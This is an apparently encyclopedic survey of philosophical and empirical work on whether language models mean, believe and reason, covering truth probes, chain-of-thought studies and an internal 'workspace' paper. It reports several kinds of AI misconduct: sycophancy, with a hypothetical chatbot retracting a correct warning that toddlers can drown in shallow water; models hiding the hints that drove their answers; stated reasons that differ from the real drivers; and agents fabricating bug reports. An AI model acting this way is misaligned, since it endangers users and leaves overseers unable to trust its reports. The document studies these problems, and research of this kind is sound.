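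A few links to the world might be enough to determine what a model's words mean. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model, examples that paired names for reds with numerical colour codes. The model could then match names for blues to their codes. It had apparently learned how colours relate to one another, so it could place the rest from a few examples. But the colour codes are also text, and they stand for colours only because people use them that way.

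In 2021 Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they repeat patterns from their training data according to probabilities. The charge is that language models learn to predict text without access to what it is about or what its writers intended, so their output means nothing to them. The premise is a fair description of pretraining on text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that the metaphor is compatible with models having learned internal structure, so finding such structure doesn't refute it.

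The claim about meaning needs further support, because a system can learn things that its training data never state. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, gives the example of early networks that learned a vector v for each word from raw text. In these networks,

v(queen) − v(king) ≈ v(woman) − v(man)

although nobody had marked any of the words as masculine or feminine. This shows that text can reveal how meanings are related, but not that it can connect words with things. Grindrod himself suggests that a model trained on an elaborate artificial language whose expressions referred to nothing would probably predict it very well. If so, good prediction is not evidence that a model's words refer to anything.

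Goldstein and Levinstein object that the parrot argument would also apply to people, whose learning involves a great deal of statistical pattern recognition. They are right that statistical learning doesn't exclude meaning. But people also see and touch the things that words refer to, and Bender and Koller's argument is about what a learner misses without that experience.

Another reply is that meaning does not have to involve a link to the world. In conceptual role theories, a concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of inferences. As Millière and Buckner explain, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that language models can learn such roles from text, and that concepts such as "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although they refer to nothing. But it is hard to see how relations among words alone could determine when a sentence is true. Ned Block, who developed a leading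 theory of this kind, also required concepts to connect perception with action.

### Meaning from a linguistic community

People can talk about Aristotle without having met him, even if some of their beliefs about him are false. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained this by the history of words. Someone names a person or thing, others pick up the name, and later speakers refer to the same person or thing because a chain of use leads back to it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this causal-historical view to language models. The names in a model's training text already belong to such chains, so the model's words could refer as long as the model counts as a member of the linguistic community.

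Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use a name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. It is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner report several responses. Steffen Koch argues that the design of language models takes the place of this intention, since engineers build them to continue past patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and holds that even mechanical repetition can pass on reference. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to libraries, whose contents get their meaning from the people who wrote them. But they note that a chatbot can draw a picture out of typed characters and make up names for its parts, and it can't have inherited what those names refer to. They suggest that an account of these names might have to appeal to intentions, if attributing them to the model best explains what it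 does.

The causal-historical view makes it plausible that when a chatbot writes "Aristotle", the word refers to Aristotle. A critic who compares chatbots to books can accept this, since the name refers to Aristotle in a book as well. But the view also shows that borrowed reference is compatible with having thoughts, because a person's belief about Aristotle is their own even though it depends on what other people wrote. Whether a state of the chatbot is a thought depends on whether it plays the right role in the chatbot's activity, as the person's belief does in theirs and the ink in a book does not.

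Grindrod also distinguishes meaningful language from meaningful mental states. An ant that happens to trace an English sentence in the sand has not said anything, but a chatbot's sentences come from a system that engineers have fitted to an existing language. Grindrod applies Ruth Millikan's idea that words, like the toad's perceptual states, have functions, some of which depend on the words matching the world. He concludes that a chatbot can use words meaningfully even if nothing inside it represents the world the way a mind does.

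*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* objects that this cannot justify attributing mental properties to the chatbot, because Millikan's theory is neutral on whether the chatbot intends to do what it does with words. The objection is correct, though Grindrod's conclusion doesn't require those mental properties. Whether a sentence has meaning is a separate question from whether its speaker has thoughts. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, a person who recites French sentences phonetically has beliefs and desires, whether or not the sentences are meaningful. Conversely, a chatbot's warning about the pond might be a meaningful English sentence without any thought behind it.

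Coelho Mollo and Millière make the stronger claim that a model's internal states can have original meaning. They think the causal link with the world can pass through text, as it does for people who know Aristotle only from books. They also think the states could acquire the function of representing the world in several ways, including training on human feedback. Examples in a prompt might give the states this function by setting a standard of correctness beyond predicting the next word. Records of a game might also do this, if there are enough of them for the model to pick up the rules.

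Grindrod finds it odd that so much should depend on posttraining, which he regards as relatively marginal. GPT-3 was already impressive without it. But posttraining can be a small part of training and still change what the training selects for. It also matters more now than his argument assumes, because the most advanced models learn during posttraining to write out intermediate steps, which makes them better at solving problems.

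### Meaning and consciousness

Some philosophers hold that only phenomenal consciousness can give a state original meaning. This view, called phenomenal intentionality, has some appeal because physical facts often seem not to settle what a state is about, as with the toad. A person who consciously thinks of a fly, by contrast, seems to know that they have a fly in mind. Searle also tied aboutness to consciousness.

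On this view, a chatbot that feels nothing has no thoughts, whatever researchers find by probing or editing its activations. Most philosophers who accepted the view would have to deny that AI systems think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites a 2020 survey in which 82 per cent of professional philosophers rejected or leaned against the claim that current AI systems are conscious, and 3 per cent accepted or leaned towards it. The survey predates today's chatbots. Consciousness also wouldn't be enough for thoughts about a drowning child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions that a robot might have the consciousness of a dog and not understand human language.

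Opponents can point to states that seem to have content without being conscious, such as the beliefs people keep in dreamless sleep. A defender can reply that these beliefs count because they could become conscious. That reply does not cover early vision, where the brain processes edges and distances in ways that nobody can become aware of. Scientists explain what people see partly by what these early visual states represent, and sometimes misrepresent. A defender has to treat that content as derived or as a useful fiction. Those who explain representation by information, causes and functions can accept that these states really have content, and they have no general reason to deny similar states to a machine that feels nothing.

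### Models that see and act

Many current AI systems learn from more than text. Goldstein and Levinstein cite models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, which process words and images in a shared space, so a picture of a cat and the word "cat" can have related representations. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't apply to such models as it stands, because they are trained on more than the form of language. These models also have something like the sensory representations that Harnad called for.

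An image reaches the network as numbers, just as text does. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe models trained to predict whether a picture and a caption belong together. This training teaches a model which images go with which words, which is another relation between representations. Pictures do add a more direct causal link to particular things. A photograph of one identical twin shows that twin and not the other, even if they look exactly alike, because only one of them stood in front of the camera. This causal link strengthens the case that the model's states carry information about the world, but it doesn't show that they have the function of doing so.

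Training on the results of actions can help give a model's internal states the function of tracking things in the world. Google's PaLM-E, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, combined a language model with a robotic arm that could find and pick up a bag of potato chips on request. If engineers adjust a model's weights according to whether the arm gets hold of the bag, they favour states that track where the bag is, regardless of how a human would rate the attempt. Coding agents write software, run tests on it and try again when the tests fail, but test results are a less reliable guide because a faulty program can pass. Giving a camera or an arm to a model that is already trained changes what it can do, but doesn't change what its training selected for.

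Some objections apply to these systems as much as to text-only ones. Searle's answer to the robot reply already assumed a camera and motors, so anyone who finds it convincing will find it just as convincing here. Anyone who thinks original meaning requires consciousness will still want evidence that the system is conscious. Bender and Koller's point about communicative intentions also still applies, because a system could represent a child in a pond without meaning to tell anyone about it. To mean its warning as a person would, it would need attitudes such as beliefs and intentions as well as states with content.

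## Belief in AI systems

To believe something is to take it to be true. People typically act on what they believe, draw conclusions from it, assert it when asked, and are surprised if it turns out to be false. A state can represent something without being a belief. Someone reading a thriller, for example, may picture a bomb under a table without believing that one is there. So if researchers find a state in a chatbot that represents a claim, they still have to find out how the chatbot uses that state before concluding that the chatbot believes the claim.

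Chatbots sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. This makes it hard to judge whether they believe what they say. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether a toddler can drown in ankle-deep water, and it correctly says yes. The parent replies, without giving a reason, "I don't think that's right." The chatbot apologises and says that water that shallow is safe. Whether it believed its first answer, and whether it then stopped believing it, depends on what belief is.

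### Belief as interpretation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one reasons from its physical makeup and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its maker intended, as people do with alarm clocks. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict many of its moves without knowing how it is built, by assuming that it wants to win and knows that its queen is under attack. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs, and that there is no further question of whether it really has them.

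Philosophers call this kind of view interpretationism. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, interpretationists ascribe beliefs and desires together. A system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. This leaves several ways to interpret the chatbot's change of answer. Perhaps it believed its first answer until the parent persuaded it otherwise. Perhaps it still believes that toddlers can drown in ankle-deep water, but wants to please the parent. Or perhaps it never had a belief on the subject, only a tendency to produce whatever reply suits the conversation so far.

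These interpretations lead to different predictions. Suppose the parent next asks for safety rules for a paddling pool. A chatbot that has changed its mind should omit the warning never to leave a toddler alone in the water, while one that is only being agreeable might include it. If small changes in the wording of the request determine whether the warning appears, the intentional stance predicts very little, and an interpretationist has no reason to ascribe a belief either way.

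Goldstein and Levinstein regard this kind of instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs, so disagreement between conversations is no more puzzling than disagreement between people. This doesn't explain the parent's case, because the parent received both answers in the same conversation. The second is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its shifting answers are evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs. This reply fits the case better, but it needs independent support, because otherwise a defender could explain away any inconsistency as lying.

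Changing one's mind does not show that one had no belief. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a system must be able to change its mind to have beliefs, because anyone who believes something is obliged to give it up in the face of strong contrary evidence, and nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models can learn within a conversation, even though their weights stay fixed after training. They cite experiments in which GPT-2 learned from examples in its prompt much as an ideal statistical reasoner would, and improved as the number of examples grew. But the parent's objection contained hardly any evidence. If the chatbot changed its answer when someone cited a medical study but not when someone merely disagreed, it would be responding to evidence in the way Helton requires. If it changes its answer in both cases, these changes do little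 to show that it has beliefs.

### Davidson on belief and language

Donald Davidson was also an interpretationist, but he set a much higher standard for belief. He asked how someone could interpret a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter has to assume that the speaker is mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, because otherwise the interpreter could not connect the speaker's words with the world. The speaker's beliefs must also largely fit together. A belief would not be about toddlers if it had no connection to any beliefs about water, breathing or danger.

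Davidson went on to argue that only creatures with language have beliefs. He thought that having a belief requires having the concept of belief, which means understanding that what one takes to be true might be false. Someone who reaches into a pocket for a coin and finds none is surprised, and he thought this surprise involves recognising that the earlier belief was mistaken. He argued that creatures acquire the idea that truth does not depend on what anyone thinks, and that they do so by interpreting what others say. He therefore denied that dogs have beliefs. People say that a dog barking at an oak believes the cat is up there, but nothing the dog does shows whether it believes that the cat is in an oak, in the oldest tree in the garden, or in the tree it barked at yesterday.

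Unlike dogs, chatbots produce sentences that easily distinguish these contents, and they can explain what a false belief is. But the chatbot in the example apologized for being wrong when it had been right. This shows that it can use the vocabulary of error, but perhaps not that it distinguishes being mistaken from being contradicted. Davidson also thought that people come to have thoughts about particular things partly by responding to the same objects as other speakers, which would count against a model that learned only from text. Many philosophers reject his condition that a believer must have the concept of belief, because infants and animals seem to believe things without it. If they are right, a chatbot could fail Davidson's test and still have beliefs.

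### Dispositions and internal states

Eric Schwitzgebel argues that believing something means being disposed to act and react in certain ways. People who believe that there is beer in the fridge, for example, tend to go there when they want one and say yes when someone asks whether there is any. They also tend to draw conclusions, such as that they have something to offer a guest, and to feel surprised if the fridge is empty. A creature with only some of these dispositions is somewhere between believing and not believing. Schwitzgebel calls his view superficialism because the mechanism underlying the dispositions makes no difference. An octopus or an alien with a very different interior could also believe that there is beer in the fridge.

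The chatbot that gives way seems to be such an in-between case. It tends to answer correctly when someone asks a neutral question and to deny its answer when someone objects. If it lacks conscious experience, it doesn't feel surprise either. A superficialist can describe all this and then decline to say whether the chatbot "really" believes that ankle-deep water is dangerous, since there would be nothing left to discover. People can be in-between cases too, such as someone who insists that the ice on a lake is safe but won't step onto it.

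Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor think there is something left to discover. On their view, believing that toddlers can drown in ankle-deep water requires an internal state with that content. The state must also have the causal role of a belief, combining with other beliefs to produce conclusions and with desires to produce actions. So two chatbots could back down in exactly the same words for different reasons. The parent's objection might have changed the state in one chatbot, while in the other the state remained but no longer determined the reply.

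Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists will find it easier than interpretationists to settle whether AI systems have beliefs. Evidence from behaviour is more limited for language models than for people, but researchers can inspect and edit everything inside a network, which they cannot do with a person's brain. However, representationalists face their own version of the instability problem, because a state that guides a chatbot's replies under one wording but not another may not have the role of a belief.

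### Four standards for belief

To look for beliefs inside a network, researchers need to know what would count as finding one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards. They start from the observation that the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't work on language models. For example, economists can pay someone for an honest forecast. If the person announces a probability x that something will happen, they receive 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it does and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If the probability they actually have in mind is p, the payment they should expect is

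1 − p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x²

which is highest when x = p. Anyone who wants as much money as possible should therefore say what they really think. But researchers can't pay a language model, and it is not clear that it would care about money if they could. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that researchers should look for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way in which the network marks a sentence as true or false and uses that mark in producing its output.

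Their first standard is accuracy. What researchers read from the network should mostly be true on subjects the model has had ample opportunity to learn, such as the capitals of countries. Researchers ascribe beliefs partly to explain why the model succeeds at so many tasks, and false beliefs would rarely explain that. The standard applies only where people know the answers, so researchers can't use sentences such as "humans have free will" to test for accuracy.

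Coherence means that a model's beliefs are consistent with one another. If the model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should believe that the dog is to the left of the cup and disbelieve that the cup is not to the right of the dog. Researchers can test this without knowing which beliefs are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not be confident both that it is and that it isn't.

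Uniformity requires that researchers can read a model's beliefs on different subjects in the same way. A method that worked for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities would reveal little about what a model believes on a new subject. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this is a practical requirement, and that a model without a single representation of truth might still track truth separately for different subjects.

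The last standard is use. Suppose someone about to walk out into the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers edit the state that supposedly marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, so that it marks the sentence as false, the model should recommend the newspaper. Use is harder to test here than in Othello-GPT, where the rules of the game determine which moves should follow from an edited board. What follows from a belief depends on the model's other beliefs and its goals. Even a model that was trying to deceive people would do better with true beliefs.

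AI systems can meet each of the four standards to a greater or lesser degree, as people do, since people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time, but suggest it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation, which is what the parent would have wanted.

### Truth probes

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell tried to find an internal representation of truth by giving a language model many true and false sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". They recorded the activations for each sentence and trained a probe to tell true sentences from false ones. The probe was highly accurate on their data. Levinstein and Herrmann then noticed that the data contained no negations, and added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell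 from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the layer and the training method, which is roughly as good as guessing. The probes failed even when Levinstein and Herrmann included some negated sentences in the training data.

Collin Burns and colleagues used a method that did not require anyone to say which sentences were true. They trained a probe on pairs consisting of a statement s and its negation. If P(s) is the probability of truth that the probe gives to s, training reduces the quantity

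[P(s) − (1 − P(not s))]² + [the smaller of P(s) and P(not s)]²

The first part of the formula is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second prevents the probe from giving every sentence a probability of one half. This method looks for coherence alone. It also turned out to be fragile, and Herrmann and Levinstein explain why. The property of being true according to most Westerners, for example, behaves in the same way as truth, or nearly so, and a probe that finds such a property will satisfy the formula without tracking what the model believes.

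Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark subtracted the average activations for false sentences from the average for true ones to find a direction in activation space that might represent truth. They could make a model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by moving its activations along this direction, which is evidence that the model uses it. But the direction sometimes differed even between closely related groups of sentences, such as positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity, the condition that a model represent truth in the same way across domains.

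Later work improved these probes but did not settle what they measure. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues showed that models seem to use at least two directions, one for truth in general and another that reverses when the sentence contains a negation. That would explain why earlier probes, which mixed the two, failed on negated sentences. In 2025 researchers at Apollo Research trained probes that detected most of the deceptive replies in their tests, but they did not consider the probes a robust defence. Goldstein and Levinstein reviewed the evidence in 2026 and still found it inconclusive on whether language models have beliefs.

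A probe trained on undisputed facts might detect either truth or acceptability to users, because the true sentences in that set are also the ones users will accept. In the example of the chatbot that gives way, the parent rejects a true statement, so a change in the probe's reading could mean that the chatbot has changed its mind or only that it has registered the parent's disagreement. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to train and test probes on conversations in which users reject true statements and accept false ones.

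### Beliefs that show in choices

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (June 2026), Freedman and Toni studied belief through behavior, in the spirit of Schwitzgebel's account. They had language models choose between two options and then name the most important reason for the choice. In one theme, the options were drugs and the aim was the best outcome for patients over five years. Each drug had a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, adherence (whether patients keep taking it), safety and durability, and neither drug was ever better on all four. Other themes involved public policies and software. They tested four families of models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

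For each theme and model setting, they used 400 problems to fit a simple statistical model of the choices:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Each d is the difference between the two options on one attribute, and each β is the weight that attribute seems to carry. If β for safety is large and drug A is much safer, safety contributes strongly to choosing A. The attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice appears to drive it. The researchers then tested the formula on another 100 problems.

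The formula predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices on the new problems, but the attribute that the models named as most important matched the one that appeared to drive the choice only 61.0 per cent of the time. Mismatches were more common when the two leading attributes contributed almost equally (42.0 per cent of cases) than when one clearly dominated (11.0 per cent). The models did not name attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the label's border, the models named it in no more than 0.3 per cent of cases.

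In three settings, the researchers also tested which attribute mattered by removing information from the problems. In the 314 cases where the stated reason and the apparent driver differed, removing the information about the apparent driver changed the model's choice 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 36.0 per cent for the stated reason. So in these cases the formula was usually a better guide to what affected the choice than the model's own explanation.

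Freedman and Toni claim only that this supports a weak kind of "superficial belief", limited to the decision at hand. That seems about right. When they changed the order of the attributes, swapped the options or asked again, two answers to the same problem agreed 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for random answers. The weights also may not reflect beliefs at all. A model that gives great weight to safety might believe that safety does most for patients over five years, or it might favour safe drugs whatever their effect on patients. The first reading is reasonable because the prompt stated the goal, but the choices alone don't rule out the second.

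### Reading attitudes off a network

Chalmers aims to do more than find a single representation of truth. He proposes that researchers develop "thought logging", a method that would keep a running record of an AI system's most important propositional attitudes. Each entry would give an attitude and its content, and for beliefs perhaps a degree of confidence. While the chatbot was talking to the parent, for instance, the log might continue to show a strong belief that toddlers can drown in ankle-deep water, next to a new goal of agreeing with the parent. This would be very useful for safety because it would show why the chatbot had given bad advice.

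No existing method comes close to producing a thought log. A probe can test only for propositions that researchers have chosen in advance, while a thought log would have to include thoughts that nobody expected. Sparse autoencoders can find unexpected concepts, but a list of active concepts doesn't show what proposition they form or what attitude the system has to it.

A thought log also couldn't list everything a system believes. Someone who believes that Paris is in France is disposed to accept endless further claims, such as "Paris is in France or penguins can fly", and nobody stores these one by one. More fundamentally, thought logging requires what Chalmers calls a psychosemantics, a theory of which internal states amount to which attitudes, so the disagreement between Dennett, Schwitzgebel and Fodor applies here too. For an interpretationist, the accuracy of a log would depend on the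 system's behaviour as a whole, so reading one layer of a network could not establish a belief on its own.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, doubt that looking inside a network can settle the matter. They imagine a speaker whose brain contains the rules of grammar but who usually puts sentences together with quick shortcuts, using the rules only to check the shortcuts now and then. A scientist who examined the brain during speech would find the shortcuts and miss the rules, although the speaker was following the rules all along. Something similar could be true of a model's beliefs and inferences. The example shows that researchers may fail to find a belief that is there, but it does less to undermine a positive finding. If researchers could edit a state and thereby change the chatbot's advice about puddles, baths and paddling pools just as a change of belief would, it would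 be odd to dismiss that result as irrelevant.

### Ascribing and withholding belief

Cappelen and Dever think that it is easy to tell that ChatGPT has beliefs, because people can see that it answers questions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT reliably and correctly answers a variety of questions on many topics.
2. Anything that does this knows things about those topics.
3. Anything that knows something also believes it.
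4. So ChatGPT has beliefs.

By similar steps they reach intentions, goals and reasoning, and conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They set consciousness aside as too difficult. They don't think mistakes undermine their conclusion, because children also make things up, give irrelevant answers and refuse to defend what they say, and nobody concludes that children have no minds. They argue that demanding perfect performance from a machine means applying a standard that people don't meet.

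The argument is weakest in the link between its first two steps. A pocket calculator also reliably gives correct results for many sums, but few people would say that it knows any arithmetic. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a calculator doesn't answer questions in the full sense, since it neither understands them nor asserts anything. But then saying that ChatGPT does answer questions already assumes much of what the argument is meant to prove. As part of their evidence, they note that ChatGPT acknowledges a mistake when someone corrects it about the author of a book. The chatbot that gave way to the parent did the same, but the correction was false. If a model thanks people for good and bad corrections alike, its thanks are poor evidence that it has learned anything. Readers who reject the conclusion can still learn from the approach. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*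 (2026), which criticises parts of their view, accepts their point that traditional philosophical theories have built-in assumptions about human beings.

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, recommends caution with words such as "knows" and "believes". Herrmann and Levinstein quote his 2022 remark that a bare language model "doesn't 'really' know anything", since all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Shanahan suggests that when someone asks it who first walked on the moon, they are asking which words are likely to follow in the kind of text it learned from. Herrmann and Levinstein object, much as Millière and Buckner do to similar arguments, that the goal of training doesn't determine how a model achieves it. Shanahan's better reason for caution is that, in people, believing something goes with being able to check it against the world and revise it, and a model that only continues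 text can't make that check. This reason applies less to coding agents, which write a program, run it and revise it when it fails.

Avoiding the word "belief" doesn't remove the problem. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a mock dialogue, has a speaker who wants to talk about beliefs in language models. The audience objects, so she switches to "belief-like representation", then to "risk representations", and finally to "pseudo-probability vectors". Her research doesn't change, because she still wants to know whether something in the model relates to its behaviour as a person's beliefs relate to that person's behaviour.

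*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) takes a more moderate position. It examines two common arguments against ascribing minds to chatbots, one of which concludes from their failures that they don't reason. For example, language models that knew an old riddle in which a surgeon turns out to be a boy's mother sometimes gave the same answer even when the text said that the mother was dead. Such a failure can show that a system sometimes relies on a quick association without showing that it can do nothing else. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say "two", although the ark was Noah's. The paper applies this reply to isolated failures, and it works less well for a chatbot that regularly gives way to anyone who objects.

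The other argument is that mentioning beliefs is unnecessary, because training or matrix multiplication already explains everything a chatbot does. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that explanations at different levels needn't rule each other out. Nerve cells explain everything people do in a similar sense, and people still have beliefs. Besides, "it predicts the next word" fits any reply the chatbot might give, so it doesn't help predict which one it will give. Saying that the chatbot believes shallow water is dangerous does help, provided the belief shows up elsewhere in its behaviour.

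Grzankowski and colleagues are willing to attribute beliefs to AI systems, but not consciousness. When a chatbot says that it is in pain, the many descriptions of pain in its training text may fully explain why it says so, without any actual pain. Belief requires less, because in the sense they take from Fodor, a belief is an internal state with a content and the right causal role, and it needn't come with feelings or self-awareness. A critic might object that this only redefines the word. They answer that such states are a real, if simpler, kind of mental state, and that human beliefs may be states of this kind with many additional features. This is a reasonable answer, but the truth probes have so far failed to establish whether any particular model has such states.

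Finally, there may be no fact of the matter about whether AI systems have beliefs, a possibility Goldstein and Levinstein mention without pursuing. The concept of belief developed among creatures whose words, actions and inner states usually match. In chatbots they match less often, and the way people have used the word so far may not determine whether it applies. If so, the claim that AI systems have no beliefs is no more correct than the claim that they have them, and it might be better to ask what concept would be most useful for describing such systems. There would still be answers to a parent's questions about whether the chatbot will repeat its warning after an objection, and whether the same internal state affects its advice about baths and paddling pools.

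## Reasoning and the text a model writes while it works

A chatbot with no settled belief about shallow water might still think about it briefly while answering a question. The text that many models now write before they answer is an obvious place to look for such thoughts. For example, if a user asks about a child in a pond, a model might first write "The water is shallow, so an adult could stand in it" and then advise the user to wade in.

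In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave the language model PaLM eight worked examples, with every step written out, before each question. PaLM then wrote out steps of its own, and its score on a set of school maths problems rose from 18 to 57 per cent. Companies have since trained models to do this without examples. The model attempts many problems, and the company adjusts its weights to favour the kinds of text that led to correct answers. The resulting "reasoning models" may write a chain of thought thousands of words long before they reply.

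Writing helps a model reason partly because the model does a limited amount of computation on each token. In a network with L layers, information passes through L stages before the model produces a token. That token becomes part of the next input, so a model that writes n tokens can carry out up to roughly n × L stages in sequence.

The text a model writes while it works might relate to its thinking in at least three ways. The text might be the thinking itself, as long division on paper is the calculation. If so, changing the text should change the answer. It might instead report thinking that happens in the activations, in which case it should mention what influenced the answer. Or it might only aid the thinking, as pacing can for a person, and then it might help even if its content were irrelevant.

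### Hints and edited steps

Miles Turpin and colleagues tested the reporting view in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards particular answers, for instance by making (A) the right option in every worked example. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

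Reasoning models do better, but not by enough to make their text a reliable report of how they reach their answers. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so the models weren't omitting it to be brief. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded them for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in most of the settings they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

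If a model uses a hint without mentioning it, its text is an incomplete report. The text can still affect the answer, because a hint can influence which steps the model writes, and those steps can then produce the answer. People also reason their way to conclusions without noticing that someone else suggested them. Tests with easy hints may also make models look less open about their reasoning than they are. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used more complicated hints in 2025 and found that when models had to work something out to use a hint, they almost always revealed the hint in the text.

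In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested how a model's chain of thought affects its answers. They cut the text short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with rows of dots. On three of eight sets of questions, mostly school science, the chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10 per cent of the time. On a set of algebra problems, it did so more than 60 per cent of the time. The dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit didn't come from extra processing time alone. Rewording did little harm, which is evidence against information being encoded in the phrasing. The text therefore seems to have been part of the reasoning on the algebra problems. On many of the science questions, the model had probably reached an answer before it wrote anything, so any thinking took place in the activations.

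### A workspace inside the model

In July 2026 a group at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for finding unwritten steps of this kind. The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the human brain run in parallel without our awareness, and that a few of their results enter a shared workspace where the rest of the brain can use them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who can describe a plan to go shopping but not the adjustments that keep her upright in her chair.

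The researchers looked for states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. If h is the list of numbers at some layer, they measured how small changes to h affect the list at the last layer, for the same token and for later ones:

J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(this layer)

J is averaged over a thousand texts to capture what a state generally disposes the model to say, rather than its effect in one context. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, applies J to an activation and then applies the model's usual final step to produce a ranking of words. Each word corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the "J-space" consists of combinations of a few such directions, typically no more than 25.

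Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it showed up in the lens at the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction and changed nothing else, the answer became 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unwritten step produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The lens also showed the steps of longer calculations. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's ranking in that order over successive layers.

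The J-space never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in activations, yet it seems to matter more than the rest for this kind of reasoning. Without using the lens, Gurnee and colleagues identified representations of steps the model had not written down, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of 90 questions, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part. The rate for the outside part fell to 6 per cent when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

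Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. When a model had read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Suppressing the strongest J-space directions reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but the model could still judge the sentiment of a text or pick the odd one out.

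When the J-space was suppressed in these tests, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school maths problems if it wrote out the steps than if it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold in the J-space. If they are right, the same step in an argument can occur either as written text or as a passing internal state, and it may be a mistake to ask which is the real thinking.

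The paper also describes a way to change unwritten reasoning by training what a model would say about it. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks and trained it to reflect on honesty and other principles. They then tested it without interruptions on reports about software bugs that an agent had fabricated. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they suppressed the directions for words such as "ethical" and "truth", the score rose to 0.22.

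### What the critics dispute

Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space performs several functions of a workspace, but they take no position on whether models feel anything. They do not claim to have found the separate specialised processors that the theory describes, or the loops of activity that sustain thoughts in a brain. Their lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate, and the researchers cannot interpret some of its output.

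*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, are enthusiastic but stress the differences between a model and a brain. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors are more cautious. They accept that some of a model's representations are available for reasoning and report, but they aren't convinced that these form a single connected stream. Some may serve arithmetic and others creative writing, they suggest, with little influence on one another. They also point out that the lens selects directions for their effect on later text, so we should expect those directions to have wide effects.

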